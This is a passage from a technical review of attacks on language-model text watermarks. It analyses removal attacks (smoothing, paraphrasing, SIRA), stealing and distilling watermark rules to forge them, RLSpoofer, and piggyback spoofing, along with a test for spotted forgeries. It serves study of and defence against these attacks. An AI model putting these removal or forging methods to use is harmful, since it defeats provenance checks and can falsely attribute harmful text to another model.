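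The second half of this finding is well supported, but the first half is weaker than it looks. As noted earlier, estimates from samples of 100 tokens exaggerate the distance between flat distributions. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, even two samples from the same distribution would appear to be about 0.9 apart. A green-list model with δ = 1, the bias used in this test, has a true distance of 0.23 from that flat distribution but would also appear to be about 0.9 away, so the measurement barely separates good substitutes from bad ones where the distribution is flattest. For the Gumbel watermark, the result was almost inevitable, because a single key fixes the token, and almost any reference model is closer to a flat distribution than a single fixed token is.

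Distance from the original also doesn't measure damage. A position can be uncertain because twenty adjectives would fit, or because the model gives two dates similar probabilities. The small model's adjective is probably fine, but its date may well be wrong. This experiment couldn't reveal such errors, because continuations of web text rarely have a right answer.

### The smoothed text is more predictable

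Chang and colleagues measured quality mainly by perplexity and treated lower values as better. For the green-list watermark on OPT-1.3B, smoothing lowered perplexity from 14.61 to 9.57, below the 11.39 of unwatermarked text. The attack mixes in a weaker reference model, which has a perplexity of 19.57 on its own, so it should not be able to improve on the original model.

Perplexity falls because smoothing never leaves the top ten tokens of either model, whereas ordinary sampling in this test could pick any token in the vocabulary, including very unlikely ones. In one experiment that isolates this effect, from the 2025 conference version of the study, Chang and colleagues used OPT-1.3B as the reference model for attacking OPT-1.3B. The attacker then mixes the watermarked model with its unwatermarked original, so the resulting drop in perplexity to 7.0 can't come from better writing.

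Diversity also fell, from 8.22 in unwatermarked text to 6.72. This logarithmic score drops when a text repeats sequences of two to four tokens. Lower perplexity together with lower diversity indicates that the output has lost entropy. The number of candidates controls both perplexity and diversity, as the results for Unigram on OPT-1.3B show.

| Candidates per position | Diversity | Perplexity | Still detected |
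|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 3.21 | 18% |
| 5 | 6.11 | 7.46 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.73 | 9.44 | 5% |
| 15 | 7.11 | 11.73 | 5% |
| Unwatermarked text, full vocabulary | 8.22 | 11.39 | 1% |

With 15 candidates, the smoothed text is slightly less predictable but still more repetitive than the unwatermarked text. A fairer baseline would be the unwatermarked model sampling from its own top ten tokens.

The smoothed text's advantage in perplexity over unwatermarked text also disappears as the target model gets larger. From OPT-1.3B to OPT-30B, the perplexity of unwatermarked text, measured with OPT-30B, falls from 12.95 to 8.46, while that of smoothed green-list text falls only from 10.48 to 9.5. The two are about equal at 13 billion parameters. At 30 billion, the smoothed text is worse than the unwatermarked text but still better than the watermarked text, which has a perplexity of 10.23. The small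 reference model seems to limit the quality of the smoothed text, and this matters more as the target improves.

Bad text can also have low perplexity. Text from OPT-1.3B with the Gumbel watermark had a perplexity of 2.96, far below the 11.39 of unwatermarked text, because the model fell into loops. The example that Chang and colleagues print repeats one paragraph about an IBM data center several times. Smoothed text has an average perplexity of 19.25. The smoothed version of the example reads more like a news report, but it also explains "how to set up clinks that back up disks".

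Smoothing doesn't preserve an existing answer either. A smoothed Unigram text scored 54.2 for similarity in meaning to the watermarked text for the same prompt, about the same as an unwatermarked text (53.6) and well below a paraphrase (82.3). Smoothing therefore suits an attacker who wants any essay on a topic, but not one who wants to keep a particular essay.

### Paraphrasing as a baseline

Someone who wants to keep the content can ask another language model to rewrite the text. This requires no probabilities and no access to the watermarked model. Chang and colleagues added several variants for the two schemes that had best resisted rewriting by GPT-3.5-turbo on OPT-1.3B.

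| Attack | Unigram texts still detected | UPV texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Chinese and back | 100% | 58% |
| Translation into French and back | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, one pass | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, two passes | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, one pass | 0% | 51% |
| Smoothing | 5% | 20% |

GPT-4o, the stronger writer, removed the Unigram watermark completely but left more of the UPV watermark than GPT-3.5-turbo did. One pass through GPT-4o also worked better than smoothing against Unigram, so whether smoothing beats paraphrasing depends on the watermarking scheme and the rewriter. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so both rewriters are now old.

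Fixed lists are hard to paraphrase away because a word that survives the rewriting keeps its color even when its neighbors change.

### Rewriting the surprising words

If a provider hides the probabilities, an attacker can estimate them with another model. *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called SIRA that needs only the finished text. The attacker uses their own language model to compute each token's self-information, which is its empirical entropy under that model. SIRA blanks out the tokens with the highest values, and a language model fills the gaps, using a paraphrase of the original text to keep the meaning.

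In a flat distribution every token has high self-information, so SIRA finds the uncertain positions. It also finds rare tokens at otherwise predictable positions, which are worth removing because they are likely to be green. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the rare alternatives are split evenly between green and red, then with δ = 2 a rare token that appears is green 88% of the time, compared with about 51% for the likely token. This may be why Cheng and colleagues found that choosing tokens by self-information removed more watermarks than choosing them by entropy. They attribute the result to the watermark changing a token's self-information more than it changes the entropy, but SIRA computes self-information with a separate, unwatermarked model, where no such change occurs.

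The tests of SIRA used 500 continuations of C4 texts by OPT-1.3B, each 230 tokens long, with versions of Llama 3 as the attacking model. At the detectors' default thresholds, the 70-billion-parameter version removed at least 98.8% of the watermarks in each of the seven schemes. The results differ when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

| Watermark | SIRA, default threshold | SIRA, 1% false positives | GPT-4o, 1% false positives | DIPPER, 1% false positives |
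|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, context width 1 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Unigram | 0% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 89.0% |
| UPV | 0.4% | 25.2% | 53.0% | 74.8% |
| SIR (the list depends on meaning) | 1.2% | 48.4% | 66.2% | 64.6% |
| Gumbel | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The percentages show the share of texts still detected. DIPPER is a model trained specifically for paraphrasing. The near-perfect success rates for Unigram, UPV and SIR thus depend on lenient detectors. In a smaller test on Unigram, SIRA lowered the average z-score to 1.85, well below the default threshold of 4 but far above the 0.12 of human writing. Against the ordinary green list and the Gumbel watermark, plain paraphrasing already removed the watermark from nearly every text, so SIRA could improve on it very little.

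After GPT-4o rewrote text watermarked with Unigram, 73.6% stayed detectable here, but Chang and colleagues found that none did with the same scheme, target model and rewriter. One group set its detection threshold on unwatermarked model output and the other on human writing, and they may have given GPT-4o different instructions. Such a gap makes it risky to compare removal rates across studies.

To check whether the choice of tokens matters, Cheng and colleagues also blanked out the same share of tokens at random in 50 Unigram texts, using the default threshold.

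| Share of tokens blanked | Watermarks removed, random choice | Watermarks removed, highest self-information |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 80% |
| 50% | 66% | 88% |
| 60% | 78% | 92% |
| 70% | 80% | 96% |
| 80% | 82% | 100% |

This is the most direct evidence that the signal sits at uncertain positions. With the same number of tokens replaced, targeting the surprising ones removed 14 to 28 percentage points more watermarks than choosing tokens at random, which already removed most of them. Paraphrasing twice without blanking any tokens removed 56%. SIRA is not very precise, though, because it blanks 70% of the text by default. When it blanked only 30%, it removed 32% of UPV watermarks instead of 94%.

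Replacing so much of the text loses some of its meaning. ChatGPT rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how well each attack preserved the original. GPT-4o's paraphrases scored 8.25, while SIRA scored 8.02 with the 70-billion-parameter model, 6.84 with the 8-billion model and 6.10 with the 3-billion model. Deleting words at random scored 2.59.

### Counting only texts that are still good

Li and colleagues compared attacks by two measures, because an attack that removes a watermark by ruining the text achieves little. The raw success rate is the share of detected texts that the attack makes undetectable. The quality-gated rate is the share of all texts that lose their watermark and score at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text.

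The experiments tested five attacks on six watermarks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). They used three sets of 100 prompts, drawn from C4, everyday instructions and book reports. This gave 261 runs and 26,096 texts, excluding smoothing runs on Mistral that had no matching small model. The detectors had a target false positive rate of 1%. The table shows averages for C4.

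| Attack | Raw success | Quality-gated success |
|---|---|---|
| SIRA | 90% | 51% |
| Rewriting by an ordinary language model | 87% | 69% |
| Smoothing | 85% | 29% |
| DIPPER | 82% | 59% |
| Repeated small rewrites with a quality check | 79% | 36% |

The two columns have different denominators. The raw rate excludes texts that the detector missed from the start, while the quality-gated rate counts them as failures, so the gap between the columns reflects more than lost quality.

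Smoothing removed 186 of 191 detected SynthID-Text watermarks from Llama and Qwen texts, but only 49 of the resulting texts passed the quality check. Ordinary rewriting removed 178 of 192, and 170 of the rewritten texts passed. The average grades were below 2 for smoothing and above 4 for rewriting.

This low grade is puzzling in theory. SynthID-Text is distortion-free, so redrawing tokens from the model's own probabilities should give text about as good as the original. But Li and colleagues describe smoothing as an attack that edits existing text token by token, and they adapted it to fit a common editing procedure. If the attack replaces a token but keeps the words after it, the sentence may no longer make sense. Their result is good evidence against smoothing as a way to edit finished text, but weaker evidence about an attacker who lets the model write a new answer.

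A language model told to rewrite a passage without changing its meaning keeps names, numbers and set phrases, which carry almost no watermark signal. It changes the wording that could have been different, which carries nearly all of the signal. Ordinary rewriting therefore concentrates on the uncertain positions without measuring any model's confidence, and because the rewriter has the whole passage, its new words fit together. Changing words also changes the seeds computed from them, which is especially damaging to SynthID-Text because its context width is four.

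Rewriting had the highest average success rate on C4 for each of the six watermarks when only outputs graded 3 or higher counted, and it still did when the required grade was raised to 4. It did not lead for every individual model. On Qwen texts with SynthID-Text, SIRA reached 87% and rewriting 85%, while on Llama texts SIRA reached only 43%. A language model assigned all the grades, with no human raters. In a supplementary check, Li and colleagues found 254 unusable outputs, including empty ones, but only 20 of these had counted as successes, too few to change which method ranked first.

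A quality-gated rate can be low because the watermark was weak before the attack, as it was for SynthID-Text on the everyday instructions. Rewriting scored 85% on C4 but only 52% on those instructions. Before any attack, the detector had flagged 113 of the 200 instruction texts, compared with 192 on C4. Rewriting removed 112 of those 113 watermarks. Weaker watermarks are expected in answers that are shorter or leave the model less choice.

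### When a stolen rule helps

Attackers who have learned something about the secret rule could in principle choose their edits even better. Li and colleagues tested five such methods on green-list texts from Llama with δ = 2. B4 learns to imitate the watermarked model's distribution and then rewrites text to avoid it. JSV, the earlier stealing method of Jovanović and colleagues, counts which tokens follow which contexts. MIP calculates a likely green list from collected texts. SCTS prompts the model in ways that reveal words' colors, then swaps green words for red ones of similar meaning. DE-MARK, described earlier, compares pairs of tokens. The table gives quality-gated success on C4 and includes DIPPER, the best attack without stolen information in all four settings.

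| Context width and γ | DIPPER | B4 | JSV | MIP | SCTS | DE-MARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1, γ = 0.25 | 59% | 72% | 42% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| Width 1, γ = 0.5 | 63% | 60% | 41% | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| Width 3, γ = 0.25 | 80% | 78% | 53% | 44% | 46% | 0% |
| Width 3, γ = 0.5 | 80% | 83% | 48% | 55% | 37% | 0% |

Only B4 beat DIPPER, by 13 percentage points in one setting and by 3 in another. With about 100 texts per result, chance could easily produce a 3-point difference and might just produce a 13-point one. The clearest benefit came at width 1 with γ = 0.25, where blind rewriting left the most signal.

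The other four methods failed in different ways. SCTS preserved text quality, with average grades above 4, but removed only 22% to 49% of the watermarks. JSV removed 75% to 88%, nearly matching or exceeding the best blind attacks, but its texts averaged only about 3 points. An attacker who knows a token's color knows which word to avoid but still has to find a suitable replacement. Knowing the color also reduces the number of edits needed, but this matters little when a language model can easily rewrite every sentence.

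Most of these attacks worked better at a context width of 3 than at 1, even though a wider context is meant to make the watermark's rule harder to steal. Each changed word disrupts more scores at width 3, which outweighs the loss of accuracy in the stolen rule. DE-MARK is the exception and removed nothing at width 3. Li and colleagues list a context width of 1 among its settings, which would explain the failure, but DE-MARK succeeded at width 3 when they used it for forging.

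Attacks that use stolen information can also be slow. Not counting preparation, SCTS took 40 to 46 hours to process 100 texts, and DE-MARK took about 11 hours. B4 took less than 20 minutes, but the attacker first had to collect texts from the watermarked model and train the imitation.

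## Forging a watermark

A forger has to produce text whose tokens are linked to the secret key without having the key, whereas an attacker removing a watermark only has to break that link. Forgery requires either some knowledge of the secret rule or a text in which the watermarked model has already created the link.

Some forgers estimate the watermarking rule from the model's outputs, then favor the tokens the rule appears to favor. They can learn the rule only from places where the watermarked model had several plausible tokens, and can apply it only where their own model does too. Other forgers train a model on watermarked text. That text also needs entropy, but after training, the preference for certain tokens is stored in the model's weights. A forger can also change a few words in a genuine watermarked text without learning the rule. The altered text can still pass as watermarked if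 the original had enough entropy to score well above the detection threshold.

### Favoring tokens that look green

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated the estimation of green lists and used the estimates to write new text. They count how often each token follows a given context in the watermarked model's responses and compare this with its frequency in ordinary text. A token that is more frequent in the watermarked responses gets a score, which the forger uses to make their own model more likely to choose it. Where there is too little data, the score is zero and the forger's model chooses green tokens only by chance.

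Their main target was SelfHash, a green-list scheme that hashes each token and the three before it. The token's color depends on the token itself and on whichever of the four has the lowest hash value. Researchers had considered SelfHash safe from forging because any particular sequence of three tokens is rare. But a single token often determines the list, so the attacker can also use evidence from one-token contexts, which are far more common. Leaving out this evidence cut the attack's success rate from about 80% to below 50%.

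The attack used 30,000 responses, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, but using about 10,000 gave nearly the same results. The attacker had no access to the detector or to unwatermarked responses from the target. A forgery counted as a success if the detector flagged it at a 0.1% false positive rate and GPT-4 rated it at least 6.5 out of 10. The table gives results from *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* for creative writing prompts, with Mistral 7B as the attacker's model.

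| What determines the green list | Forgeries of a 7B Llama model | Forgeries of a 13B Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Unigram, a fixed list) | 79% | 80% |
| The preceding token | 82% | 93% |
| The token itself and the lowest hash value (SelfHash) | 81% | 86% |
| All three preceding tokens | 54% | 77% |

The scheme that combines all three preceding tokens was the hardest to forge but the easiest to remove. The paraphrasing model DIPPER removed the watermark from between 71% and 92% of long texts, compared with at most 3% for SelfHash. An attacker who has learned the rule can reverse the bonus to avoid green tokens while paraphrasing, which raised DIPPER's success against SelfHash to between 76% and 90%. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that being easier to forge does not make a scheme harder to remove, since a stolen rule helps an attacker do both.

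### Later tests of stolen rules

Li and colleagues tested two forging methods on green-list watermarks from Llama 3.1 8B with δ = 2. They used the method of Jovanović and colleagues and DE-MARK, which queries the model to compare pairs of tokens. Each result comes from 100 forged texts. The quality check again required a Prometheus score of at least 3 out of 5.

| Context width and γ | Genuine texts flagged | DE-MARK forgeries flagged | DE-MARK forgeries flagged and good enough | Jovanović forgeries flagged |
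|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1, γ = 0.25 | 80% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| Width 1, γ = 0.5 | 56% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Width 3, γ = 0.25 | 71% | 100% | 55% | 1% |
| Width 3, γ = 0.5 | 59% | 98% | 56% | 1% |

In these runs, the detector flagged no ordinary unwatermarked text, and it flagged DE-MARK's forgeries more reliably than genuine watermarked texts. A genuine watermarked text can fall below the detection threshold when the model has few plausible next tokens. A forger can compensate by favoring green tokens more strongly or writing less predictably, though Li and colleagues do not establish whether this explains the difference. About half of the forgeries failed on quality, and the average grades were between 2.5 and 3.0. DE-MARK was also slow, taking more than 11 hours per 100 texts and about 20,000 token queries.

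The other method failed almost completely, although its original success rates were around 80%. An, Park and colleagues (2025) also reran it in *DITTO* and got results in between. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flagged 4% to 28% of the forgeries, even without a quality requirement. Neither group explains the gap. The target models, watermark settings and implementations differed from the original ones, so these tests can't identify the cause. But they show that the original success rate doesn't automatically carry over to another model and setup.

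### Training a model on watermarked text

A forger can also train a model to imitate the watermark. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) call this watermark distillation in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. In the version available to an outsider, the attacker collects texts from the watermarked model and trains another model to predict them token by token, without needing to know which scheme the operator uses.

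Gu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked texts of 256 tokens each, about 164 million tokens. The trained model wrote 200-token continuations with ordinary sampling. The table gives the real detector's median p-value for these continuations, which would be about 0.5 for unwatermarked text. All the green-list schemes had γ = 0.25.

| Watermark | Genuine watermarked text | Text from the trained model |
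|---|---|---|
| Fixed green list, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Fixed green list, δ = 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Green list, width 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, width 1, δ = 1 | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| Green list, width 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel, width 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel, width 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel, width 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that low-distortion watermarks are harder to learn, but they use "distortion" loosely, and the table shows two separate effects. Lowering δ from 2 to 1 weakens the evidence in each token. Where the distribution is nearly flat, the leak falls from 0.47 to 0.12 nats per token, so the student has about a quarter as much to learn from. The lower δ also weakens the genuine watermark.

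The genuine Gumbel watermark is almost equally strong at context widths 2 and 4, but the student learns it well at width 2 and hardly at all at width 4. Each token leaks about as much information at the larger width, but that information is spread over far more contexts. The plain Gumbel watermark also made the text repetitive at width 2, with 34% duplicate three-token sequences. The student copied this repetition, which gave it an advantage that a forger might not want.

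Watermarks that are harder to learn may still be learnable. For the green list of width 2, Gu and colleagues trained a student five times as long on more data, this time giving it the watermarked model's full probabilities. The median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012, and they saw no sign that learning had leveled off.

A forger can make the trained model's text more predictable without weakening the forged signal, provided that the model learned the rule from text with enough entropy. For the green list of width 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 improved the median p-value from about 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁹, and always choosing the top token gave 5 × 10⁻⁹. Training made the preference for green tokens part of the model's own logits, so dividing the logits by 0.5 doubles that preference along with everything else. SynthID-Text, by contrast, loses signal when the temperature falls.

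Gu and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Llama 2-Chat 7B with a green-list watermark of width 1. Llama 2-Chat gave no harmful answers to a set of toxic questions. An imitator based on Alpaca-7B, a model with weaker safety training, gave harmful answers to 71% of them, and the median p-value of these answers was 0.002. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would attribute more than half of these answers to Llama 2-Chat, but one with a z threshold of 4 would attribute fewer than half. The median answer was 593 tokens long, and for 200-token excerpts the median p-value rose to 0.04.

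An and colleagues strengthen the imitation by separating the watermark from everything else the student learned. They compare the student's logits before and after training and average the differences over many contexts. Changes specific to one subject should cancel out, leaving the shift toward tokens the watermark favors. They then add a multiple of this average to the untrained student's logits during generation.

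This attack was tested on a green-list watermark, with Llama 3.1 8B as the victim and Llama 3.2 3B as the forger's model. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 70% of the forged book reports and 75% of the genuine ones. With training alone, it flagged 34% of the forgeries. But it also flagged 9% of the unwatermarked 3B model's book reports and 14% of its creative writing, so the detector's real false positive rate was many times the nominal one. The forgeries were still flagged far more often than the unwatermarked text, but these detection rates overstate how well the forgeries would do against a properly calibrated detector.

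### Forging distortion-free watermarks

A forger can also learn the rule behind a distortion-free watermark, because all the text the forger sees was generated with a single key. A student model can learn which tokens that key favors, as one did for the Gumbel watermark at width 2. Gu and colleagues also tested a scheme that reads its random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of computing them from the preceding tokens. Even when each response could start at any of 256 points in the sequence, the detector separated the student's text from human text with an AUC of 0.97.

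An and colleagues' attack on SynthID-Text worked for creative writing but essentially failed for book reports. In creative writing, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 84% to 89% of their forgeries, close to the 97% to 98% for genuine watermarked text. In book reports, it flagged 13% of the forgeries written with the 3B model and 6% of those written with a 1B model, compared with 9% and 7% for the same models without any watermark. An and colleagues conclude that their method can learn any artificial statistical bias, but the book report results contradict this, and they don't explain why the attack failed there.

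### How much probability a forger can move

Whatever the method, a forger has to shift probability toward tokens that the detector rewards without spoiling the text. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, prove a limit on this shift. They start from an ordinary next-token distribution, whose most likely token has probability p, and allow the forger to change it by at most a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence C. No set of tokens can then gain more probability than the largest λ that satisfies

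λ·ln(λ / (1 − p)) + (1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ) / p) ≤ C.

The left side is the budget needed to raise the combined probability of all the other tokens from 1 − p to λ. As p approaches 1, this quantity grows without limit for any fixed λ, so the probability that a forger can move within the available budget shrinks to zero.

The table shows the result for a budget of 0.1 nats. The theorem's limit is loose because it does not subtract the probability the tokens already had. The last column gives the largest gain actually possible.

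| Top token's probability | Limit from the theorem | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

When the most likely token has probability 0.99, for example, the forger can raise the other tokens' total probability from 0.01 to 0.08. The maximum increase shrinks slowly as the top token's probability approaches 1, and at 0.9999 the same budget still allows an increase of about 0.02.

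The same limit applies to genuine watermarks. At a position where one token has probability 0.99, a green-list bias of 2 gains only 0.018 on average, so the forger loses little by leaving such positions alone. The theorem also concerns only probabilities, and Huang and colleagues use the divergence budget as a stand-in for preserving meaning. But, as with the smoothing attack, changing a date can do far more harm than changing an adjective.

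The RLSpoofer attack applies the theorem by focusing on uncertain positions. The attacker has the watermarked model paraphrase 100 texts, then uses the pairs of originals and paraphrases to train a small paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning. Training rewards tokens that a reference model rates as more likely when given the watermarked version than when given the original. This reward is multiplied by 1 − p, so a token at a position with p = 0.5 gets 50 times the weight of one at p = 0.99. A separate reward favors paraphrases that keep the original meaning.

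With this weighting, the attack succeeded 56.5% of the time using a 4-billion-parameter model against EWD, a green-list scheme whose detector gives more weight to high-entropy tokens. Success fell to 35.5% when the attack weighted all positions equally and to 28.0% when it favored predictable positions. The rewards were small for numerals and larger for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a forger should focus on positions where several wordings are possible.

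The table compares three attacks that all use Qwen3-4B: RLSpoofer, training on 10,000 pairs, and An and colleagues' method. The forged watermark was Llama 3.1 8B's, and the texts were 500 tokens long. A forgery counted as successful if the detector flagged it and it stayed close enough in meaning to the original text.

| Watermark | Training on 10,000 pairs | DITTO | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
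| Green list | 57.0% | 36.5% | 58.0% |
| EWD | 51.3% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| SWEET (bias only where entropy is high) | 37.3% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| Unigram | 28.0% | 2.3% | 54.8% |
| PMark (distortion-free, based on meaning) | 21.5% | 16.5% | 36.3% |
| PF (distortion-free, keyed choice of token) | 6.0% | 3.5% | 62.0% |

RLSpoofer's success rate is hardly higher on the ordinary green list and EWD, so its main advantage there is that it needs far fewer examples. Its most striking result is a 62% success rate against PF, where training on 10,000 pairs reached only 6%. Huang and colleagues attribute the 6% to PF being distortion-free, but the amount of data may matter as well. Their 10,000 pairs contain about 5 million watermarked tokens, whereas Gu and colleagues used 164 million to learn distortion-free schemes.

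The PF result is also fragile. With more training data, the same model's success rate fell sharply, to about 21% with 50 training pairs and 25% with 200. Four other small models reached between 29% and 50%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pattern left by a distortion-free scheme becomes harder to capture as the training set grows.

Another result raises doubts about what the forger learned. A model trained only on SWEET texts fooled the PF detector 47% of the time, while a model trained on PF texts fooled the SWEET detector 0.25% of the time. PF and SWEET choose tokens by different rules, so learning SWEET's green lists shouldn't help with PF. Some of the success against PF may therefore come from a general feature of the rewritten text that raises PF scores, rather than from learning PF's secret rule.

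### Changing a few words of genuine text

In the simplest forgery, the attacker takes a text that the watermarked model wrote and changes a few words to change its meaning. The remaining words still carry the watermark, so the attacker doesn't need to know the key, the scheme or any token's color. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) calls this piggyback spoofing and credits it to Qi Pang and colleagues.

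Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer that includes the sentence "This medicine is safe for children", and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". At a context width of 4, this affects at most five scores. If the answer had a nearly flat distribution at every position, its expected z falls from 10.8 to about 10.5. In the mixed text from earlier, where half of the positions are nearly certain, z falls from 5.6 to about 5.5. Both stay well above a threshold of 4. Lowering the average z to that threshold would take about 26 such changes in the flat text and 12 in the mixed text, as calculated earlier.

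High entropy therefore makes a watermark harder to remove by light editing but easier to exploit for spoofing. It can raise the text's z-score so far above the detection threshold that an attacker can change the meaning without falling below it. A text with a z-score of 4.1 has almost no margin, so a single edit could make the detector miss the watermark, even if the edit is only an honest user fixing a typo.

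The words that matter most to the meaning, such as names, doses, dates and the word "not", often carry almost no watermark signal because the facts leave the model few alternatives. A forger who changes one of these words therefore loses little signal at that position, although the change also alters the scores of the next few tokens if the scheme uses preceding tokens to score each one.

A watermark's robustness lets an attacker forge it by editing genuine watermarked text. If a watermark survives any ten edits, the detector must flag every text within ten edits of a genuine one, including texts that say the opposite. Any proof that a watermark survives adversarial edits therefore also proves that this kind of forgery works. A watermark that breaks after any edit would prevent this forgery but would be trivial to remove.

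Piggyback spoofing is limited mainly by what the model will write. The attacker needs a genuine text that is already close to the desired one, and Huang and colleagues point out that this leaves much less freedom than writing from scratch.

### Telling forged text from genuine text

A forger who learned the watermark's rule from examples knows it only for word sequences that occurred in those examples. After other sequences, the forged text contains green tokens only at the chance rate. An operator with the key knows the rule for every sequence, and Gloaguen and colleagues use this difference to test whether a text that the detector flagged is genuine.

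Their test measures the correlation between whether a token is green and how common the token and its context are in a large collection of ordinary text. In forged text, common sequences should be green more often, because the forger is more likely to have seen them.

Entropy complicates this comparison. Common sequences are often predictable, as in stock phrases, where the watermark can't influence the choice of token and the token is green only at the chance rate. Genuine text therefore tends to have fewer green tokens in common sequences, which makes the correlation negative. Its size depends on how predictable the text is, so no fixed baseline suits every text. When Gloaguen and colleagues tried one, the test flagged too many genuine texts as forgeries.

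They solve this by giving the operator's model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and having it write a continuation with the real watermark for comparison. The operator then subtracts the new text's correlation from that of the suspicious text and divides the difference by the variation expected by chance. For genuine text, the result should follow a standard normal distribution. If it is too far from zero, the operator concludes that the text is forged.

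Gloaguen and colleagues tested forgeries of watermarked text from Llama 2 7B, made with the stealing method of Jovanović and colleagues and the training method of Gu and colleagues. The table shows the share of forgeries that the test detected when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine texts as forgeries. The measured rate was between 0% and 1%.

| Forging method and context width | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
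|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing, width 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing, width 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing, width 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Training, width 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Training, width 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The stealing attack may have been easier to identify at width 3 than at width 2 because the watermark had a bias of 4 instead of 2. A stronger bias should increase the contrast between sequences the forger knows and those they don't.

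Text length is the main practical limit on the test. The forger's individual texts had at most 400 tokens, so Gloaguen and colleagues joined several to reach the lengths in the table. An operator can do this only with texts known to come from the same source. In another experiment, with prompts from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, the test detected 3% to 25% of 200-token forgeries at the same 1% setting.

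Collecting more examples helps a forger only a little. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave the training method nine times as much data, the share of 1,000-token forgeries identified at a 0.1% false positive rate fell only from 94% to 87%. Many word sequences are so rare that even a much larger collection doesn't contain them.

The test also works for some distortion-free schemes. For the Gumbel watermark, it identified about 90% of 500-token forgeries, but it also wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine texts, above the intended 1%. For the scheme with a long secret sequence, it identified 65% of forgeries when responses could start at 4 points in the sequence and 30% when they could start at 256.

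The test offers no protection against a forger whose knowledge of the watermark has no gaps, so a leaked key would defeat it. Gloaguen and colleagues leave out the fixed green list because earlier work had shown that a forger can learn it perfectly. They give no guarantee against future methods and suggest that a forger who learns the lists adaptively might avoid leaving the same traces. The adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues chooses among several hypotheses as it writes, but it still learns from a fixed collection of texts, so it should have similar gaps.

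Piggyback spoofing, in which someone reverses the meaning of a genuine text by changing a few words, is harder for this approach to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues checked that human edits to genuine text do not raise the rate of false accusations. Honest users would want this, but the spoofed text is also an edited genuine text, so the test has no basis for treating it differently.

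## Model size, post-training and fluency

A common worry is that watermarks will weaken as language models improve, because a better model is often more certain of the next token. But entropy depends on more than model size. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in entropy because their developers used different training data or different post-training. Post-training teaches a model that already predicts text to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Temperature and task also affect entropy, and few experiments change one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

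### Rewriting prose and code with models of different sizes

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of model sizes. In its experiments, 17 instruction-tuned models from the SmolLM2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, rewrote existing texts with a watermark. Rewriting leaves less room for a watermark than free writing does, because the model has to keep the original meaning.

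For prose, Fernandez and colleagues had models rewrite 100 passages of about 200 tokens from novels by Charles Dickens. Larger models generally wrote better versions but left weaker watermarks. Only small models combined a very strong signal with acceptable text, while larger ones did better when a weak signal was enough. Some of the larger models' advantage in quality may come from how it was scored. The score measured how predictable a rewritten passage was to Mistral 7B given the original, which may favor larger models because a model with low output entropy tends to write predictable text.

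Gemma 3's outputs had so little entropy that almost none of its configurations produced a strong watermark, even with the smallest, 1-billion-parameter model. Size therefore can't be the only explanation for a weak watermark.

For code, Fernandez and colleagues had the models rewrite 1,138 short Python functions and ran each result against its unit tests. The table shows the Llama results with the Gumbel watermark. The first number in each cell is the share of programs that passed, and the second is the share of those that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

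| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.2 | Temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% / 1% | 44% / 7% | 16% / 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% / 1% | 73% / 5% | 53% / 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 3% | 89% / 11% | 71% / 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 90% / 0% |

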